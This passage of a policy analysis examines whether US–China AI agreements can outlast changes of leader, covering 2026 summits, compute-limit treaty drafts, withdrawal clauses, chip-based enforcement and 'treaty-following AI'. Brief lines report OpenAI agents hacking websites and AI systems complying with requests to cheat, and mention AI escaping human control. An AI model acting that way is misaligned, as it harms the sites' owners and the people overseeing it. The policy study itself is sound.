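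| Commitment under Biden | Form | After January 2025 | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Separate but matching statements | Apparently kept, not repeated | None |
| AI talks with China | Meetings of officials | Lapsed, then replaced in 2026 | Officials' time |
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations | Political commitments | Largely ignored, though the testing institute survived | A small budget and some diplomatic work |
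| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, signed but not ratified | Ignored | Fairly low, with wide discretion over companies |

### A fixed calendar on one side

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That arrangement can last only until January 2029, when Trump's term ends, because the US constitution bars him from another. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, and Xi, who is 73, has no known departure date.

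China can plan around American elections by hurrying to settle with a friendly president or holding back concessions until it knows who comes next. The United States can't plan around a Chinese succession in the same way, because it might come next year or in fifteen years. A succession could also bring a sharper change than an American election, as Leeds and colleagues' results on alliances in non-democracies suggest.

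Invented figures can illustrate how much scheduled elections affect the risk that a country will turn against an AI agreement. Two American presidential terms will begin in the next ten years. If each new president has a 30% chance of opposing the agreement, the chance of at least one hostile president is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If China has an even chance of changing its leader in that time, and a new leader there also has a 30% chance of opposing the agreement, the chance of a hostile successor is 15%. If there is also a 5% chance each year that each country's sitting leader turns against the agreement, the risk rises to 71% for the United States and 49% for China. Elections make the American risk higher, but a partner that watched only elections would badly underestimate the risk from China.

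### How analysts see the risk

Analysts who commented on the 2026 summits worried about American politics, mostly about Congress and chips. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Trump and Xi both wanted to strengthen their personal ties before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. He said Democrats were signalling that they would push for stricter export controls on advanced chips, and that Beijing expected trouble. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option".

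Chinese scholars have been more cautious. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy alone could. This implies some concern about what happens after the two leaders leave office, though he did not say so. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. His remark suggests that people in China had wondered whether the losses would change it.

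Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the summit would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China. If he is right, the next election matters less, because any likely winner will compete with China. None of these analysts gave a future president's change of mind as the reason a deeper AI agreement was out of reach, so the evidence that turnover is hindering one is indirect.

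A Democratic successor might also want more than Trump has agreed to. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats may endanger the incident channel mainly by tightening export controls on chips. If Beijing responded by suspending contacts, the channel could close even though both American parties wanted it open.

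### Changes of policy without a change of leader

Trump's own position changed within two months. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that he wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". After the summit he told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". By 20 November he was promising guardrails because the technology might be "too super". Growing technical outages and the hacking of several websites by OpenAI's agents may have persuaded him. According to KJZZ, the outages had already led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But on 19 November he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, so he may see a bargain between two powers as something quite different. He could also return to his earlier position.

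Trump's administration continued to compete with China while he held talks with Xi. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met.

China has changed course several times under Xi, and some of those changes are directly relevant to an incident channel. In August 2022 it suspended several military contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November. An emergency channel is of little use if one side closes it whenever relations are bad, and that can happen without a change of leader.

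A series of conferences on military AI allows a rough comparison of China and the United States. Both endorsed a joint call to action at The Hague in 2023. At the next conference, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the document and China declined. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 countries signed, but neither China nor the United States did. China had stopped endorsing the documents under the same leader, while the United States stopped after a change of president. The three texts differed, though, so each government may have objected to the new wording rather than changed its mind.

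The closest precedent for an international understanding on AI is the one Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015, that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Trump's first administration agreed in 2017 to continue it. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreed limits. China denied stealing secrets. If the American account is correct, the political commitment survived a change of party in Washington, then failed because of the conduct of China, whose leader had not changed.

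### What a few cheap promises can show

Trump inherited too few commitments from Biden to give a useful rate of failure. Even if four such commitments had all survived, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. The commitments were also all subject to the same election and the same new president, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

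Of the four understandings, the promise that required no action survived best, while the talks and summit work, which needed officials to keep doing something, faded. We would expect this if a new government stops working on the inherited commitments it doesn't value without bothering to repudiate them. A count of formal withdrawals would miss nearly all of this, because the United States did not formally withdraw from any of the four.

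None of this shows how a president would treat an agreement that limited training runs or let foreign inspectors into data centres. Such an agreement would impose real burdens, which would give opponents a reason to campaign against it. The incident channel could provide a modest test sooner. An American or Chinese laboratory will probably have an accident someday that its government would rather keep quiet. If a president who did not set up the channel uses it then, despite some embarrassment to the country's own companies, that will be better evidence of whether successors keep AI agreements than the 2025 transition.

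## Proposals for AI agreements that outlast the governments that sign them

Some researchers have drafted AI agreements that would require much more of governments than attending talks or answering an emergency call. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt in the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The institute, based in California, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Finke proposed a limit that would end after five years unless the parties renewed it. A halt lasting decades would have to survive several American presidents, and even the five-year limit would run past at least one inauguration.

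Both proposals limit how much computation developers may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models trained with that much computation, but people could keep using existing ones.

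### How an AI limit differs from a missile cap

A cap of 100 missiles restricts Arden about as much in its tenth year as in its first, but a limit on computation weakens over time because developers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or a factor of 81 over a four-year presidential term. By the end of the term, a training run just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could achieve roughly what takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP today, not far below the threshold for the ban.

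Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods and let an international technical body revise the thresholds. But an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, could veto the body's changes, and amendments would need the council's consensus. A new American president who disliked the agreement might not need to leave it, because vetoing changes for four years would have much of the same effect.

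Countries would also give up more by limiting AI than by scrapping missiles, which usually saves money. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for years. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt would mean losing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. An opposition party could promise voters that it would reverse all these losses.

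Arden needs a year to rebuild its missiles, but a country that left the AI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues could start training models almost at once. The draft lets countries keep their AI chips, under monitoring, because running existing models is valuable. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay training by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues doubted that this was worthwhile. Their draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, they did not think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Leading laboratories now use AI for more of their research, so an agreement signed today would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models too.

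Rejoining an AI agreement would not undo the damage done while a country was outside it. If a government hostile to the agreement trains a dangerous model during its four years in office, its successor can rejoin but may be unable to recover every copy. The United States, by contrast, could leave the Paris Agreement and come back because a few years of extra emissions did not make later cuts pointless.

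An AI limit is easier to sustain in one respect because a few companies dominate chip production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. AI chips usually last only a few years, and under the draft, members could buy new ones while outsiders generally could not. A middle-sized country that left would therefore slowly lose its computing power. This kind of outside penalty can keep a hostile successor government in an agreement. It would threaten the United States and China less, because the United States has great influence over the supply chain and China is building its own.

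### How much danger a successor must believe in

The danger of a race might itself keep a government in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI hardware, modelled this for two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race and a catastrophe that harms both sides are each worth 0. If r is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins a race that doesn't, that state does better to comply when

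W(1 − r)w < 1.

With W = 1.5 and r = 10%, the agreement holds as long as w is below 74%. The inequality implies that even certain victory is not worth the risk if r is above 1 − 1/W, which is 33% here. The paper gives this threshold as 1/W, or 67%, apparently by mistake.

Aarne and Petrie were considering secret cheating, where w, the probability of winning, includes the benefit of a head start. A state that leaves openly gives up most of the head start but keeps any lead it already had. Suppose the United States would win an open race 70% of the time and values winning at 2. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% values leaving at 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98, so it narrowly prefers to stay. Its successor has the same lead and values winning equally, but puts the risk at 5%. It therefore values leaving at 2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 1.33 and chooses to leave.

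Such a successor could easily find experts to support it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Inspectors cannot settle a disagreement about this risk the way they can settle one about how many missiles Belmar has.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country that is behind could offer concessions to the leading country. In this example, China would have to make staying in the agreement worth more than 1.33 to the new American government. The true threshold may be higher, because the model assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe for everyone. They accept that states would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than the formula implies.

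### Leaving, clause by clause

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft treaty with much the same aim as Scher and colleagues' agreement. The withdrawal terms in its Article XV are almost identical to theirs, while Finke's are much looser.

| Clause | *Article XV* | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, then agreed conditions for relaxing the limit, a two-year extension or termination |
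| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | The same | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties before leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | The same | None proposed |
| Who oversees this | A single agency, the ISIA | The technical body and members of the Executive Council | Nobody |
| After leaving | Protective actions still possible | The same | Not specified |

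The first two drafts differ substantially only in who supervises a departing country. Under Scher and colleagues' version, Chinese officials could help oversee the dismantling of American data centres. This might reassure China more than assurances from an international agency, but it would give an American president a powerful argument against complying. The withdrawal clause does not suspend a departing country's seat on the council, so the United States might also help supervise its own exit.

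The duty to certify that a departing country cannot build dangerous AI is the most unusual part of both drafts. Scher and colleagues say they found no ready precedent for it. The United States could leave the ABM Treaty and then build the defences the treaty had banned, but a country could lawfully leave these agreements only by giving up the means to build dangerous AI. A new government that wanted to build superintelligence would gain nothing from a lawful exit, so it would probably keep its chips and break the agreement.

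The outcome would then depend on how the other members responded. Outside emergencies, they would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the draft would allow "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Military threats might deter a small country, but they would be much less credible against the United States or China, each of which could answer an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons.

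### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke based the four-month notice period on a case in which a member would have good reason to leave. In this case, a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre to hold them. Members need to be free to respond before that country catches up. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, while the fastest completed expansion of a frontier facility took about four. A member that gives notice on the day building starts would therefore be free no later than the day the outsider's chips switch on.

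This is a better basis for a notice period than most treaties have, but it depends on members noticing the construction at once. If they take two months to find it, they could be two months late. Finke adds that faster construction would call for shorter notice, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

Scher and colleagues want members to stop a country outside the agreement with export controls and, if necessary, force, rather than leave and race against it. Their 12-month notice period would instead give time to remove a departing country's chips. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days, so precedent would support either proposal.

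Neither notice period would keep a new president in an agreement for long. If the president who takes office on 20 January 2029 gave notice that day, the United States would be out on 20 May 2029 under Finke's terms, with 44 months of the term left, or on 20 January 2030 under a 12-month rule, with 36 months left. The longer period matters more late in a term. To leave before the next inauguration, a president would have to give notice by the end of the third year under a 12-month rule, but could wait until September of the fourth year under Finke's terms. Either rule would stop a president who had just lost an election from withdrawing before the winner took office.

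The remaining members also need time to prepare, which Finke's calculation doesn't address. A departing member may already have the data centres that the outsider still has to build. Four months would let its partners get their own chips ready, but they might have kept fewer chips or dismissed the staff who knew how to use them.

### What happens when five years are up

Finke's agreement would create an organisation to work out when governments could safely relax the limit. The conditions for doing so would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke modelled this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members began by committing to research, but Finke's restrictions would apply from the start.

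Finke also considered conditions that governments could specify right away, but each gave someone a way to manipulate the result. If the limit ended after a period without serious AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident. If it ended when all the major powers had joined a single AI project, one of them could refuse to join. A panel of experts might declare AI safe, or still dangerous, when the governments in power at the time thought the opposite. Finke expected the risk of being overruled to deter some governments from signing.

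A fixed term, like the one in Finke's proposal, makes it easier for a hostile successor to leave. The new government can decline to extend the agreement, whereas it would have to announce its withdrawal from an agreement of unlimited duration and take the blame. Finke assumes that China and all 32 members of NATO have signed. If each of these 33 governments independently has a 5% chance of opposing an extension, the chance that none does is 0.95³³, or about 18%. Finke therefore suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

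An agreement's expiry date can matter as much as the voting rule. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2021. Donald Trump's administration left office without agreeing an extension with Russia. Joe Biden became president 16 days before the deadline and extended the treaty for five years. If the deadline had fallen a month earlier, under Trump, the treaty would probably have ended then. It allowed only one extension and lapsed in February 2026.

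A minimum term can bind governments for longer than a notice period can. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could not end before the last day of 1936, and then only if a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after opponents of the limits had gained control of its naval policy, and the treaty ended for all members on the earliest possible date. It had lasted through many changes of government, although some members had built ships over the limit.

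An expiry date would also encourage AI companies to prepare for the end of the limit. They could spend the fifth year building data centres and lobbying against renewal, so the race might restart faster than it had stopped. Finke thinks the agreement might have to restrict these preparations too.

### Chips that enforce the agreement

Engineers might be able to build part of an agreement into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip. It could give other countries proof of what the chip had been doing, or block computations that the agreement banned.

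With the first kind, which they call a *verification-based* agreement, each government proves that it is complying, and the others respond if it stops. This would make secret cheating much harder, provided nobody had a large stock of ordinary chips. But it would not stop a new government from leaving openly, because that government could stop supplying proof and still run whatever it liked on its chips.

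In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips enforce the limit themselves. Changing the rules requires digital signatures from all the major powers, so a new American president could not lift the limit without China's consent. The United States could make new chips without the extra processor, but that would take time and other countries would probably notice.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless thought that verification would probably be more stable, because it gives a cheat less of an advantage. If one side breaks a verification-based agreement, the other can start racing as soon as it finds out, whereas if one side secretly discovers how to unlock its chips under a ruleset, the other's chips stay locked. Suppose the cheat's chance of winning is 55% under verification and 80% under the ruleset. With W = 1.5 and r = 10%, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.74 under verification and 1.5 × 0.9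 × 0.8 = 1.08 under the ruleset, so only verification deters it.

The ranking reverses if the main danger is a successor that openly leaves the agreement. That government has no secret way to unlock its chips, and under a ruleset it has to wait for new chips. Governments should therefore prefer a ruleset if they worry mostly about elections, and verification if they worry mostly about hidden laboratories.

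A ruleset would also conflict with the right to withdraw. The agreement would have to specify whether China must help unlock American chips if the United States gives notice and leaves lawfully. If China must help, the ruleset would bind a new American government only until the notice period ends. If China can refuse, the right to withdraw would mean little, and critics could fairly object that the result of one election had bound voters in the next.

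Each government would pass its signing key on to its successor, along with the power to block changes. The rules might also expire every few months unless the signatories renewed them, which would force everyone to install updates. If renewal needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down the chips in both countries by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, neither could do this, but a government that disliked a new restriction could keep some of its chips on the old rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest several technical remedies and leave the details for later research.

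Companies already sell chips with security processors, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that these would withstand an attack by a determined government. Rival countries would have to design or check the new processors together and inspect the factories. Aarne and Petrie estimate that if inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Nobody has tested such a system between rival states. The comparison between the two kinds of agreement also rests on assumed values for W, r and w.

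### Shared control of data centres

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers to exit that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. They could require all new chips to have a licence that several countries must keep renewing. Or they could put important data centres in other countries, where the host could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

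Any of these could make leaving openly very damaging, because a new president could not order the chips to keep working. They would do less to prevent secret cheating, since a cheating government would use chips its partners did not know about. A partner could use its power to punish a breach only after learning of it.

If an agreement lets one country switch off another's chips, that power also passes to the first country's next government. Suppose Belmar could disable Arden's missiles if Arden broke the cap. Arden would be safe as long as Belmar's government used this power only to enforce the cap, but a later government might use it in a quarrel over fishing, or just before a war. AI chips run hospitals and banks as well as laboratories, so many governments would probably refuse to give a rival such a switch. Licences are somewhat safer, because a refusal to renew gives the owner time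 to object before the chips stop. Data centres abroad depend on the host country's politics, which can also change at an election.

Only arguments support the three proposals. The closest precedents are inspection systems, such as the cameras and seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites. These systems detect forbidden activity, but they don't let one country shut down another's power stations.

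### AI that follows the treaty

Governments are likely to give AI systems more of the work that officials do now. This could remove an obstacle that an incoming government usually faces if it wants to break a treaty. An official who thinks an order breaks a treaty may object, delay or tell a journalist. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that a loyal AI system would be less likely to do so. It cites experiments in which machines carried out requests to cheat much more often than people did.

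The paper's remedy is for states to deploy only AI systems that refuse to break a chosen treaty. Before acting, such a system would:

1. identify any part of the treaty that its planned action might breach;
2. work out the plausible meanings of that part, consulting the rulings of a designated tribunal if the text is unclear;
3. estimate how likely the action is to be a breach;
4. refuse if the likelihood is above an agreed level.

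Treaty-following AI systems would make some secret cheating harder. An American official could not get one to plan a banned training run, although the official could still ask human engineers or use a different AI system. They would do little to stop a government from withdrawing lawfully. The paper leaves open how such treaties should deal with withdrawal, but a system that read the treaty correctly would presumably stop treating it as binding once the notice period ended.

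A new government would not have to wait that long. The paper argues that states should be legally responsible for what their AI systems do because it expects them to keep the power to pause or stop those systems at any moment. That power would also let a successor switch off all the treaty-following systems on its first day and replace them with ones that obey it. Other countries might detect the change if the systems had to run through a shared server that checked their legal reasoning. They could then respond to the change but not reverse it.

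Some evidence suggests that AI can do the legal work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students. The arguments received average to superior scores, with a few nearly perfect, though judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In other experiments, AI systems gave plausible legal answers but had not used the method they described. None of these experiments tested whether such systems could restrain a new government. The paper accepts that nobody yet knows how to verify that another state's systems follow a treaty and will keep doing so after each update.

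### The case against binding limits

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against AI treaties in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, saying that the United States would be foolish to accept binding constraints on an industry it leads. They expect China and other rivals to use an agreement to catch up, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. Checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that no government or company would willingly show a competitor. They also doubt that countries with different values could agree on what "safe" AI means.

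These are serious objections to a treaty that tells developers how models should behave. They are weaker against a limit on computation, which inspectors could check by monitoring chips, without having to agree on what counts as safe. McBride and Thierer are right that falling training costs will make monitoring harder, and the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite supports this point. But their prediction that states will abandon agreements under pressure also applies to the United States. A Chinese negotiator who remembered that the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement might worry more about the next American election than about American cheating.

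A limit could also entrench a mistake if advanced AI turns out to be safe. If the limit lowered economic growth by one percentage point a year, people would be about 5% poorer after five years than they would have been without it, and about 26% poorer after thirty. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, but loosening the agreement would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so one cautious government could keep a mistaken limit in place.

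A fixed term answers this objection fairly well. If the parties cannot agree to continue, the limit ends, so the loss lasts no more than five or seven years. But a fixed term does not protect the leading country's advantage. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and five years at the same limit could easily erase it. Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe. They would rather prepare for a long halt and shorten it later, because governments can make up for lost growth but not for extinction. This argument is persuasive to someone who accepts their estimate of the risk, but a sceptical successor would reject that estimate.

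The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on whether slowing AI development would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which rivals do not know how close the others are to a breakthrough, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that racing makes companies and countries neglect safety.

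Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that military and civilian AI are too similar for ordinary arms control. Instead of a treaty, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Those that had paid to meet the standards might then lobby a new government to preserve them, and no clause in the other drafts would give companies a reason to do this. But the cartel would not limit how powerful AI became.

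Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could approach a full halt in four stages. In the first, they would issue a joint declaration and share some information. The second would include secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits and a formal agreement would follow. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would fit the second stage. Moving slowly would let each country see how the other's next government treats a small promise before relying on it for a large one. But waiting for each of two stages to survive a new American president could take eight years. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, developers would by then need about 1/6,600 of the computation for the same result, and inspectors would have to find far smaller data centres.
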